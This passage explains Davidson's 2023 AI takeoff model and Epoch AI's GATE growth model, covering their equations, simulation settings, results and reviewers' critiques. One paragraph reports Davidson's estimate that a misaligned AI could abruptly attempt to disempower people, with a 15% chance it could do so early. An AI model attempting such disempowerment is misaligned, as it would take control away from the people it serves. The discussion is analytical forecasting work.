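| Whole economy, Davidson's own judgement | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

Takeoff lasts longer for research tasks because Davidson allows for research being easier to automate, so a count based on research tasks starts earlier.

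In the third row, the median training requirement for AGI drops from about 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³¹. This requires a smaller effective FLOP gap, and companies can cross much of it by using a larger share of existing chips for one training run.

For the last row, Davidson adjusted the results by eye. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. Otherwise he made takeoff about 30% longer, to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks.

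The median date for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gives with the same training requirements. A tenth of the simulations reach full automation by 2030, and at least a tenth haven't reached it by 2100.

Davidson also expected less than a year to pass between AGI and superintelligence, which he defined as AI that very significantly surpasses people at essentially all cognitive tasks. His main reason was that AGI would increase the work going into software research more than tenfold. He gave about a 65% chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which software improves faster and faster on a roughly fixed set of chips. But if AGI needed less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there might not be enough chips to run enough copies for this.

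### From eight years to three

A calculation that Davidson did first makes the simulations easier to understand. It assumes that the gap is a factor of 10,000 and that AI doesn't help with research. Companies can cover a factor of ten by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. After that, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 1,000 takes most of a decade. Davidson's total was about eight years.

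Modelling investment in more detail raises this to 12 years, and letting AI automate research and production lowers it to five. A short calculation gives nearly the same reduction. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that without AI's help x would fall steadily from 1 to 0 in one unit of time. If automation makes progress 1/x times as fast, the time left is x²/2 instead of x. At x = 0.8, where takeoff starts, the time left is 0.32 instead of 0.8, which is 2.5 times shorter. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the extra work from running many copies of AI and the growing difficulty of research.

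Varying all the inputs lowers the median from five years to three. This is partly because the simulations discard large gaps that would imply AI is already automating much of the economy, and partly because research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Growth in world output speeds up just as sharply in the simulations. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time for output is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 with two, and 0.7 with one. Davidson thought this growth was too fast, because companies in the model adopt AI without delay.

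In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected a couple of doublings to take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and later ones slightly more than half as long. Christiano had guessed that each doubling would take about half as long as the last. A doubling that takes a quarter as long is at the boundary of Christiano's definition of fast takeoff, so Davidson's forecast is hard to classify as slow or fast.

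### How the 10,000 simulations work

Davidson gave almost every input a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are spread evenly on a log scale. For r, the returns to software research, the three values are 0.8, 1.25 and 5, so a quarter of the initial draws are below the threshold of 1.

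The training requirement for AGI is the exception. It comes from Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold, with a 4% chance instead of 10% that even evolution's computation wouldn't be enough.

Some of the model's inputs are correlated. If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually does in the others, and a high training requirement usually comes with a larger gap and slower growth in investment. Davidson suspected he had made these correlations too strong, which would make extreme results too common. But no input can fall outside his chosen range, which has the opposite effect.

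When a combination of sampled values implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program keeps the training requirement and redraws everything else. This lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

Davidson also varied one input at a time and found that the training requirement affected takeoff speed most, followed by the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work at once, and r. The evidence for the first two is very indirect, so the spread in the table mostly reflects Davidson's uncertainty about numbers that nobody could measure. The spread doesn't include the chance that the equations are wrong.

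### The playground

Epoch AI published the model as an interactive website. In its "playground", users can enter their own values and see tables of results and graphs of the main variables, such as software, hardware, training spending and world output. They can read why Davidson chose each of his preferred values, and can load and change his best-guess, conservative or aggressive scenario. The best-guess scenario reaches full automation in 2040, and the aggressive one in 2027.

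Other pages on the site present the two sets of simulations, the test of which inputs matter most, a comparison of scenarios, and a mathematical description. Epoch AI also invited outsiders to comment on the code.

With the playground, people who disagreed about takeoff could say which input they would change and see how much it mattered. One forecaster, who had published a year-by-year story about AI in 2021, changed three:

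- The training requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the figure behind the earlier story.
- The returns to software research rose from 1.25 to 2.5. This undid Davidson's decision to halve the measured value.
- The effective FLOP gap fell from 10,000 to 100, to match the lower training requirement.

AI then automated 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress accelerated explosively in mid-2028. The result was close to what the forecaster had expected, but it doesn't independently support the story, because both start from the same training requirement. It does make the disagreement with Davidson much more specific. Someone who finds 2028 absurd can ask, for instance, whether researchers would improve AGI training as quickly as they improved image recognition.

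### Conclusions that Davidson thought would survive

Davidson accompanied his January 2023 draft with a list of conclusions that he thought would hold even for people who rejected his framework. One was that takeoff could last less than a year without any sudden jump, to which he gave a probability of about 15%. His reasons were that algorithms and chips were already improving quickly, and that investment could rise steeply once AI was visibly worth trillions of dollars.

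He put the probability of a takeoff longer than five years at about 40%, mainly because AI's abilities might be very uneven. He estimated that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. But he thought takeoff would last more than ten years only if AGI was so hard to develop that even a decade of such rapid progress would not be enough.

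These figures describe what AI could do. If AI was aligned, meaning that it reliably did what people intended, Davidson expected companies to take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. If AI wasn't aligned, its effects could arrive very suddenly, when it first tried to disempower people. He thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower people while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

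Another conclusion was that, for a fixed training requirement, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. In the model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three.

One critic, whose draft Davidson helped to improve, agreed that this is true of the model's equations but did not accept that it is true of the world. A user of the model can change the gap and leave everything else alone, but in reality whatever slows takeoff might also change other inputs. If AI is hard to fit into existing workplaces, for example, takeoff could be slower and AGI could also come later. The objection seems right, and it applies to any conclusion that someone reaches by moving one slider at a time.

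### An assumption hidden in the code

The same critic found that making the hardest tasks harder to automate could make the easiest ones easier. The code calculates the training requirement for every level of automation from only two inputs, the requirement for AGI and the gap. AI that can do 20% of tasks needs the AGI requirement divided by the gap, and AI that can do 5% needs it divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7.

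With Davidson's best guesses, AI that can do 20% of tasks needs 10³² FLOP, and AI that can do 5% needs about 4 × 10³⁰. Suppose someone thinks the last few tasks are especially hard, and so raises the AGI requirement to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap between the 20% and AGI requirements to a factor of 10⁷. The requirement for 20% is still 10³², but the requirement for 5% falls to 3 × 10²⁹, about a twelfth of what it was. Investors "wake up" when AI can do 6% of tasks, so investment rises about two and a half years earlier.

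This is a flaw, because nothing about the easy tasks has changed. The critic's version of the code ties the requirements below 20% to the 20% level instead, which keeps the wake-up date the same. The flaw doesn't affect Davidson's best-guess scenario, because the critic chose the new formula to roughly match the original there. But it could mislead users who change the inputs, which the playground was built to let them do.

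### Does capability rise smoothly with compute?

Other readers doubted the assumption that 2020 algorithms would have been enough given sufficient computation. One argued that developers may have to search for the right design by training many full-sized systems that fail, and a million failures would multiply the total computation by a million. Another expected language models to help researchers find a new kind of system that needs far less data and computation, causing a jump that Davidson's model can't represent. These objections have opposite implications for takeoff speed, so they justify widening Davidson's estimate more than moving its median.

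A reader also worried that the first AGI would be too expensive to use widely, perhaps needing $100 million of hardware to do the work of ten excellent people. The reply was that the model includes the cost of running AI, but with its default settings, training an AGI takes about 10¹³ times as much computation as running one for a human working year.

Scott Alexander described the model at length on Astral Codex Ten and suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the result matches current opinion. The model's date of 2043 closely matched opinion at the time. It was also later than Cotra's updated estimate of 2040, even though Davidson had added a feedback loop that should bring the date forward. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no established opinion for it to match.

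He then found that he could remove the intelligence explosion in the playground by setting a severe penalty for having many researchers work at once, or by making it very hard for other research work to replace the tasks AI couldn't do. He thought this took values that didn't really match the evidence from ordinary economies, though a hundred million AI researchers would not be an ordinary case. The conservative scenario also had no explosion, even after he restored those two inputs to their normal values. The equations therefore don't always produce an explosion, even within Davidson's own range of inputs.

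Alexander thought people at MIRI would reject the model because they expected someone to find a new approach much better than existing ones. Their best-known argument was that human abilities appeared suddenly in evolution, after a long series of much less capable apes. Davidson thought this was evidence for a sudden jump, but only enough to double or triple the odds of one, because it was a single case and evolution differs from a research programme in important ways.

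### An outside review

Kannegieter wrote a longer review with five arguments for later dates and presented it to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish it. Two of the arguments concern factors the model leaves out: training data might get worse as AI-generated text fills the internet, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could delay chip production by about 20 months. A third is that language models of the 2020 type can't reason abstractly, however large they get. The evidence for that argument came from systems available by 2023.

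Fourth, he argued that automation would raise world output less than Davidson assumed, leaving less money for research. Kannegieter accepted in the discussion that people could still invest more by spending a larger share of output on AI.

The last argument is the easiest to test in the playground. The model raises the amount of research to a power, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the running total, so ten times as much research counts as about five times as much. Kannegieter argued for a lower power, because competing companies and countries keep secrets and duplicate each other's work. With a power of 0.1, ten times as much research counts as only 1.26 times as much, and full automation moves from 2040 to 2045.

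Another reader found delays of only two or three years with more aggressive settings, and objected that many industries have secretive competitors. Kannegieter agreed that these factors weren't unique to AI but thought the hype around it would attract more poorly informed investors, and the reader conceded this point. The reader also pointed out that an AI assistant that doubles each researcher's speed shouldn't count as doubling the number of researchers. The model applies the same penalty to both, which is a reason to use a higher power for AI's contribution. Even such an extreme penalty adds only five years, which suggests that the date depends heavily on growth in training budgets and less on how much AI speeds up research.

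### Later judgements

The model put the wake-up at around 2034, but within months of the draft Alexander considered that far too late. He suggested that investors were waking up gradually and that the model used a single date only for convenience.

Davidson told Alexander that growth levels off at the end of the simulations partly because he had left out robots that build more robots and chips. He had wanted to model the arrival of AGI and its immediate aftermath, and the model was already too complicated. Readers can therefore learn little from the model about how fast the economy would grow in the longer run.

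Cotra moved her own forecast earlier, partly because Davidson's work convinced her. One reader who later returned to the model still thought it was the best available model of takeoff, and regretted that nobody had produced a better one. Epoch AI later built GATE, which also has an interactive tool. In GATE, investment depends on expected returns instead of a wake-up date.

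## How GATE works, 2025

Before Epoch AI built GATE, its researchers Erdil and Besiroglu wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), which examined three arguments that AI able to do most human work would cause explosive growth, and nine objections. They kept Davidson's threshold of 30% a year but measured growth from the previous peak in output, so that a quick recovery from a disaster wouldn't count.

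Their argument from increasing returns is close to Davidson's, but they calculated how strong the returns must be. Suppose that doubling every input that people can buy, now including labour, multiplies output by 2^d, and that r is the return to research in the whole economy. Growth then accelerates towards infinity if r + d is above 1. Bloom's data give an r of about 0.32, so this happens if doubling the inputs raises output by a little over 60%.

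The argument from digital workers doesn't need technology to improve at all. People invest a share s of output in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each replace one worker. Output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, and saving 20% of output would be enough for explosive growth. If it takes 10¹⁶, the worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced. Hardware gets cheaper, so the higher estimate might only delay explosive growth, but the calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

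The remaining argument is that automating most tasks could produce a one-time increase in output, perhaps a hundredfold, even if growth then returned to normal. Erdil and Besiroglu considered this their weakest argument, partly because the increase could take too long to count as explosive growth.

| Objection | Their main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions would have to be nearly global, and get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper | 10–33% |
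| Land, energy or equipment runs short | Energy use and built-up land could each grow by a factor of roughly 100 or more | 10–33% |
| Automation takes many decades | The last tasks add the most to output, so growth would still speed up near the end | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, and those tasks would have to be very hard to replace | 10–33% |
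| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors in output figures haven't consistently gone one way | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | Digital workers can multiply without better technology | 1–10% |
| People prefer human providers | Output could still rise eightfold if people kept a quarter of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them could replace labour in general | 1–10% |
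| Physical limits | They are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

On regulation, they pointed out that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. But they accepted that governments could control AI training more easily, at least at first, because it needs so much hardware.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not if AI could do nearly all tasks, and that a probability below 20% was unreasonably low. Their estimate is higher than the table seems to imply. If each objection in the 10–33% group had a 20% chance of being right, each of the others had a 5% chance, and all were independent, there would be only a 27% chance that all nine were wrong. They replied that the objections aren't independent. Several of the objections require a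 low elasticity of substitution, for example, so they tend to be right or wrong together.

### Three models in one

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues published the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE*, in March 2025. They call it an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that joins a technical process and the economy in one system. It combines a model of AI development based on compute, a model of how AI automates tasks, and a growth model in which investment is a choice.

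As in Davidson's 2023 model, the three parts form a loop in which investment increases effective compute, effective compute allows more automation, automation raises output, and output funds more investment. But Davidson set the growth rates of investment himself.

### How investment becomes effective compute

Let Q be the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S the efficiency of software, which starts at 1 in 2025. Effective compute is Q·S. The stock of chips changes according to

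dQ/dt = H·i − 0.3Q

H is the number of operations that one dollar of chips can perform in a year, about 10¹⁸ in 2025. Investment i is spending minus the adjustment costs described below. Every year, 30% of existing chips wear out. Better chip designs improve only new chips, but software improvements apply to existing ones too.

Research raises H and S through a version of the idea production function. For software, it is

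growth rate of S = θ·R^λ·S^(−ω)

R is annual research spending, and ω is 1 − φ in the earlier notation. With the defaults of λ = 0.14 and ω = 0.32, ten times as much spending makes software improve only 38% faster, and each tenfold gain in efficiency roughly halves the speed of further progress. The hardware equation has the same λ, but its ω is only 0.077, so improvements in chips slow further progress much less.

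Progress in both hardware and software also slows as each approaches a maximum. The default maximum for hardware is 100,000 times its 2025 efficiency. When hardware is 316 times as efficient as in 2025, halfway to the maximum on a log scale, this limit alone halves its growth rate. The maximum for software is close to a guess. *GATE* puts it at 10,000 times the 2025 level in its table of defaults, but at 100,000 times in the accompanying text. The model separately limits total computation to keep the chips from producing too much heat for the planet.

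### Why buying chips quickly costs more

In the 2023 model, extra spending buys extra chips at the going price. This was acceptable because Davidson limited how fast spending could grow. If people could invest freely and foresee how valuable compute would be, they would immediately buy an enormous number of chips. Real suppliers couldn't deliver them that quickly, since building a chip factory takes about two years.

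GATE therefore makes chips more expensive when people buy them faster. If x is the number of new chips in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average price rises by a factor of

((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

The equation for ordinary capital is much gentler, with a factor of 1 + x/2.

| New capital in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Price factor for chips | Price factor for ordinary capital |
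|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

Investors can still double the number of chips in a year, but they pay ten times the ordinary price on average, so spreading purchases out is usually better. The 2 in the formula for chips comes from data on how long factories take to build. The exponent of 4 has much weaker support. GATE's developers chose it because they expected chip production to be harder to expand than ordinary capital, whose costs rise with an exponent of 2.

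### Training decides which tasks AI can do

Every year, the model divides effective compute between training AI and running it. Training compute accumulates in a single continuous run. This is simpler than modelling separate runs, and makes little difference when compute grows so fast that recent training makes up most of the total.

AI can do 10% of labour tasks at the start. That share stays the same until training compute reaches about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises by 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, reaching 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. The upper compute figure comes from Cotra's biological anchors, and the ratio between the two is GATE's version of Davidson's effective FLOP gap. Davidson measured the gap from 20% of tasks. Measured that way, GATE's default gap is a factor of about 200,000, compared with 10,000 in Davidson's model.

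As in the 2023 model, running an AI for longer can partly make up for a smaller training run. By default, 100 times as much computation per task replaces a factor of ten in training. Developers can gain at most a factor of about 316 this way, by using 100,000 times as much computation per task. New tasks therefore become possible, with a great deal of computation per task, once the training run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run at the start of the simulation is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

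GATE's tasks include physical work, whereas Davidson's included only the cognitive part of each job. But the training requirement comes from estimates about brains and evolution, and the model has no separate cost for robots. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues acknowledge that progress in the physical world has been slower. The default curve is therefore more plausible for office work than for construction.

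### Running AI supplies digital workers

Once AI can do a task, the number of digital workers doing it is the compute assigned to the task divided by the compute needed to match one person. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ FLOP a year per worker, a figure based on software that reads printed characters. The hardest need 10²⁴, roughly 30 times a common estimate for the human brain.

At 2025 prices and without adjustment costs, the chips for one digital worker would cost about $30 for a task halfway up the difficulty range, but $1 million for the hardest task. All the compute available for running AI in 2025 would supply only about 10,000 digital workers for the hardest tasks. AI may therefore be able to do a task long before there is enough compute to do it at scale.

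On an automated task, digital workers and people add together. The model then combines all tasks into one quantity of effective labour, W, with an elasticity of about 0.61. Output is

Y = A·K^0.35·W^0.65

where K is ordinary capital. The default setting softens the resulting bottleneck by letting people move immediately to the tasks that AI can't do. Users can also choose the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes task and people whose task AI takes over can't help elsewhere.

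In GATE, the level of other technology, A, never changes. The model therefore includes Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments from digital workers and from a one-time rise in output, but not their argument from increasing returns. The developers left that argument out partly because, if A responded to research, output would often become infinite at a finite date, and their method for choosing investment can't compare futures with infinite consumption. They admit that the omission may make the model's growth too slow.

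### Consume now or automate later

An imaginary planner makes every decision on behalf of a typical household. This is a standard device in growth theory, going back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey. Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The goal is to maximise the sum, over all future years, of

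e^(−0.05t) × (c^(−0.45) − 1) / (−0.45)

leaving out population growth. Here c is consumption per person and t is the number of years from now. The first factor discounts the future by 5% a year. The second makes each extra unit of consumption worth less to people who already have a lot.

Suppose the economy produces 100 units of output. The planner can let people consume one of them now, or spend it on compute that lets AI do 11% of tasks instead of 10% for one year, ten years from now. If capital is fixed and digital workers are plentiful, the extra automation multiplies output in that year by (0.90/0.89)^1.65, a 1.9% increase.

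If output is still 100 in ten years, a unit spent on compute now returns 1.9 units. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the planner needs at least 1.65 units to justify the wait, so buying compute is better than consuming the unit now. If output and consumption will have doubled by then anyway, the return is 3.7 units. But an extra unit is worth only 37% as much to people who are twice as rich, so the planner needs 4.5 units, and consuming the unit now is better.

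In the full model, the planner has stronger reasons to invest because trained AI doesn't wear out, so its benefit continues every year, and because automating later tasks is worth more than automating early ones. Under the same assumptions, going from 90% of tasks automated to 91% raises output by 19%. Investment stops rising when one more unit of any kind of investment is worth no more than the consumption people would give up for it. This condition replaces the 2023 model's wake-up date.

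GATE also assumes a great deal of coordination and foresight. Its planner knows exactly how much compute every task requires and takes into account the benefits to everyone. Real companies compete, keep secrets and earn only part of what their research is worth to society. GATE's developers used a planner to avoid guessing how AI markets would work, so the model has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones.

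### Adding doubt and undervalued research

Users can relax the assumption of perfect foresight. The planner then considers several possible automation curves, which are identical at first but level off at different shares of tasks. For example, the planner might assign a 50% chance to full automation and a 50% chance to automation stopping at 40% of tasks. The planner invests more cautiously until automation passes 40%, then rules out the second curve and makes a new plan.

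In this version, the true curve still always reaches 100%, so the model can show how doubt delays investment but not what happens when investors spend trillions of dollars on AI that never gets past 40%.

A second option deals with research whose benefits go to other people. By default, it makes the planner act as if research spending were only an eighth of its actual size. The program finds the best plan under this false assumption, then simulates that plan with the correct equations. The planner does not revise the plan when research goes better than expected.

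### How the computer finds the plan

No formula gives the best plan, so the program searches for it using gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. It starts with a guess for every year's decisions, simulates the economy and adds up the household's welfare. It then changes all the decisions slightly in whichever direction increases it, and repeats the process until further changes hardly raise welfare.

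The playground usually shows 80 years, but the program solves for 160. If it solved only for the years shown, the planner would stop investing near the end, because there would be no later years in which to benefit. With five free choices a year, the program has to find 800 numbers. It can calculate the best way to spread workers and running compute across tasks directly, without a search.

The search can get stuck on a plan that is better than all similar plans but not the best overall. The appendix still contains a drafting note to explain how the program avoids this. The program makes two checks, one of which compares the plan with the best result from a much simpler set of decisions. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether the result persists. Epoch AI considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers, and doesn't present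 either as its own forecast.

### What changed from the 2023 model

GATE kept effective compute, a training requirement based on Cotra's work, smooth automation and limited substitution between tasks. The main changes are these:

| | 2023 model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Grows at rates Davidson set, which rise at wake-up | The planner chooses it every year |
| Price of chips | Doesn't depend on how fast people buy them | Rises steeply with the speed of purchase |
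| Compute for training | A share that grows at a set rate up to a cap | The planner chooses it every year |
| Tasks | Cognitive | All labour |
| Default requirement for full automation | 10³⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Default elasticity between tasks | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Technology outside AI | Improves at a rate the user sets | Stays constant |
| Uncertainty | Inputs vary between simulations | Can also affect the planner's decisions |
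| Input to AI research | Human work, AI work and equipment | Money |

The last change removes the 2023 model's most important feedback loop, in which AI did a growing share of AI research. In GATE, digital workers produce goods and services but do no research. They speed up research only by making the economy richer, which lets the planner spend more on it.

Suppose that AI does all labour tasks and the amounts of chips and ordinary capital are fixed. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of digital workers and raises output by 57%. If research spending rises by the same proportion, software improves 6.5% faster. But the doubling also makes further progress 20% slower, so overall progress slows by about 15%. With Davidson's default setting for software, a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve software speeds up instead.

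The two models disagree even though GATE's software settings start from the same estimate, r = 1.25. GATE's developers began with λ = 0.4 for the number of researchers. They multiplied it by 0.35 to get 0.14, because research work grows less than proportionally with spending. If digital workers did the research directly, and their number rose in proportion to software efficiency, λ would stay at 0.4, above the ω of 0.32, and progress would accelerate.

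Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues argue that measuring research in money will become more appropriate as AI replaces researchers, and users can raise λ to represent this. In the example with fixed chips and capital, software progress speeds up if λ is above about 0.49. But GATE can't represent a gradual shift of research from people to AI, because λ stays the same throughout a simulation. Raising it changes how research responds to money in 2025 as well as after AI has replaced researchers.

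Users of the 2023 model had to assume how much companies would spend on AI. GATE instead calculates how much spending would be worthwhile, given the user's assumptions about what AI will be able to do and how much people value the future. Users can then compare the result with what companies actually spend.

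## GATE's results and the response to them

In GATE's default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) gave these figures that June in a follow-up, *AI and explosive growth redux*. The announcement of *GATE* three months earlier had put the share at 20%.

Actual spending was far lower. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put those four companies' 2025 capital spending at $410 billion, about a sixtieth of the planner's figure. That total leaves out other AI developers and includes some spending unrelated to AI, but correcting for this would still leave most of the gap.

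### Growth, automation and wages in the default run

In GATE, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Annual growth passes 20% when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% when it can do 50% to 70%. According to the announcement, the acceleration takes roughly a decade. Even with modest returns to research, the model's world economy can accumulate enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

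A short calculation shows why growth speeds up so early. If AI can already do 30% of tasks, digital workers are plentiful and capital is fixed, automating another eight percentage points of tasks within a year raises output by 22%. On GATE's default curve relating training compute to the share of tasks AI can do, this requires compute to grow about 3.4-fold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites data showing that training compute for leading models already grows four- to fivefold a year. Rapid growth in GATE therefore depends less on extraordinary growth in compute than on whether that curve is right.

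GATE's production function implies what people would earn if employers paid them what they added to output, though GATE doesn't calculate wages itself. By default, people in the model can move freely between tasks, so wages would rise while some tasks still needed people. Under the same assumptions about capital and digital workers, going from 10% to 50% automation would multiply wages by about 2.6. Once AI could do every task, a person could earn no more than it cost to run an AI system that did the same work.

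Epoch AI calls these outputs conditional forecasts, because they describe what would happen if the model's assumptions were true. Its documentation warns that investment and growth at the start of a run don't match today's values, because the planner immediately switches to the best plan. It also warns that predictions are likely to be poor near full automation and afterwards, when training compute falls to zero because the model has no tasks beyond those that people can do. The 23% figure comes from the third year of the run, and Potlogea and Ho themselves consider it extremely unlikely to turn out correct.

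### Why the planner spends so much

The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho argue that AI able to do all their work would be valuable enough to justify enormous spending in advance.

Much of that spending goes toward getting chips quickly. In the default run, investment in compute alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. But because buying chips quickly is so expensive in GATE, spending 50 times as much in the first year buys only a little over three times as many chips.

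At the start of the run, replacing worn-out buildings and machines takes about 27% of world output, which is roughly what the world saves. To invest another 24% in AI, the planner has to leave some of them unreplaced or make people consume much less. Unlike a company, the planner can order this without persuading others to fund it.

Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the plan and actual spending as some evidence that investors are making a mistake, perhaps because people copy one another or expect the future to resemble the past. If so, current investment is too cautious, and fears of an AI bubble are misplaced.

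Investors could also be responding sensibly to limits that GATE omits. Governments might restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, competitors might capture most of the benefits, and automating physical work might require expensive robots. Or GATE could be wrong about what AI will be able to do, in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho couldn't identify the main cause.

The model can't settle the question because it has a planner instead of investors. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, pointed out that complete markets would produce the same plan if research had no side effects on other people. *GATE* proposes adding markets in a later version. Wages and interest rates reflect what people expect, so researchers could then compare the model's prices with real ones well before anyone knew whether its growth forecasts were right.

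### What happened under less favourable assumptions

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model's predictions less extreme, mainly with three optional settings.

| Change to the default run | Result |
|---|---|
| The planner treats research spending as a tenth of its real size | AI investment in 2025 barely changes |
| The planner also sees a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks | AI investment in 2025 falls from 24% of world output to about 15% |
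| In addition, nobody can move to a different task | Output grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosively around full automation |
| Separately, tasks are much harder to substitute for one another | Growth usually still speeds up a great deal |

Doubt about AI's potential therefore reduced early investment much more than undervalued research did. The combined settings also slowed growth substantially, although global growth was still 12%, as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years of the twentieth century.

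Potlogea and Ho concluded that bottlenecks between tasks matter less than they had expected. But in each of these runs, AI eventually does every task, whatever the planner believes, and companies adopt it without delay. The explosive growth at the end is therefore weak evidence against people who doubt either assumption. Potlogea and Ho were reluctant to keep adding bottlenecks because they worried about forcing the model to produce the result they wanted. That worry is reasonable, but leaving out slow adoption also affects the result.

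They concluded that it was a mistake to put the probability of annual growth exceeding 30% this century below 1% or above 99%. GATE's results are enough to support this modest conclusion, but don't show where in that range the probability should be.

### Doubts about the curve and near-term growth

Outside reviewers disagreed with GATE in opposite directions. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), Benzell and Fradkin, the economists who host the podcast Justified Posteriors, put the probability of 23% world growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the GATE paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell assumed that people could do about a quarter of all work remotely. He thought AI would have to automate all of that remote work to produce such growth by 2027, because nobody could build enough robots for the physical work in time.

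Benzell and Fradkin's main objection was that GATE's developers had essentially made up the curve relating compute to automated tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has only weak evidence for where automation begins on that curve. Benzell and Fradkin tested the model on GATE's website, where users can change the inputs, load sets of low or high estimates, and compare saved runs. When Fradkin moved the start of automation closer to the compute needed for full automation, rapid growth arrived in 2028 instead of 2027. Benzell entered the most pessimistic values the site allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030.

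Benzell thought a tool for exploring scenarios should allow for one in which AI doesn't transform the economy. His objection weakens Potlogea and Ho's claim that their results are robust, because if every permitted setting leads to very fast growth, varying the settings can't show whether a sceptic is wrong.

### Substitution, costs and saving

GATE uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Benzell doubted that anyone could estimate how easily trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus, let alone that all other pairs would have the same value. He advised users to choose a low elasticity, because a few hard-to-replace tasks could hold back the economy even if most were easy to replace.

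Golub thought the elasticity would also change over time. AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more productive, but a later system might supervise or replace that professional. Golub expected this change to affect the model's main predictions. *GATE* lists the fixed elasticity among its limitations.

Golub also called several of the cost assumptions controversial, including those about buying chips quickly. *GATE* also assumes that a larger model can need less computation to do a given task. Golub noted that the largest models usually cost the most per token (a word or part of a word), so the assumption would require them to use many fewer tokens, and he wanted to see that argument in numbers. Still, he valued the explicit formulas, which give economists and AI researchers "a starting point to argue about".

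Benzell disliked the planner and had advised one of the developers, about a year before the podcast, to let users set the saving rate. Full automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who might save a different share of it, and GATE's single typical household can't represent this. Governments could also change total saving by running large deficits.

The planner also never duplicates work, so Benzell suggested dividing the training figures by five to account for five leading laboratories. On GATE's default curve, a fivefold cut lowers the share of tasks AI can do by about ten percentage points. At recent rates of growth in training compute, the cut would cause a delay of about one year, so leaving out duplicated work matters less than the shape of the curve.

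### Greenblatt's comparison with earlier takeoff models

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE's growth was too slow. In *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that the GATE website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He thought GATE was better than Davidson's 2023 model at representing how AI earns money that people then invest in chip factories. But he couldn't easily tell what else it added, or whether smaller additions, such as the cost of running AI, changed the results.

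Greenblatt's most serious objection was that GATE effectively ignores AI that is faster or more capable than people. Such AI could speed up research and might find quicker ways to build chips. GATE also has no separate category for the compute that researchers use in experiments, which he believed was larger than the compute used for either training or useful work. He couldn't find settings that represented his views, and one of his simulations never finished.

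Potlogea and Ho acknowledged this criticism. In GATE, software can only improve by several orders of magnitude in a year if the whole economy also grows at an absurd rate, perhaps above 1,000% a year. Many AI researchers think software could improve very quickly while the rest of the economy changes little, but GATE can't represent this. Potlogea and Ho took criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence in the model. It's not a strong reason, since a model can overestimate the speed of adoption and underestimate the speed of research, and these errors may not cancel out.

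### Later uses

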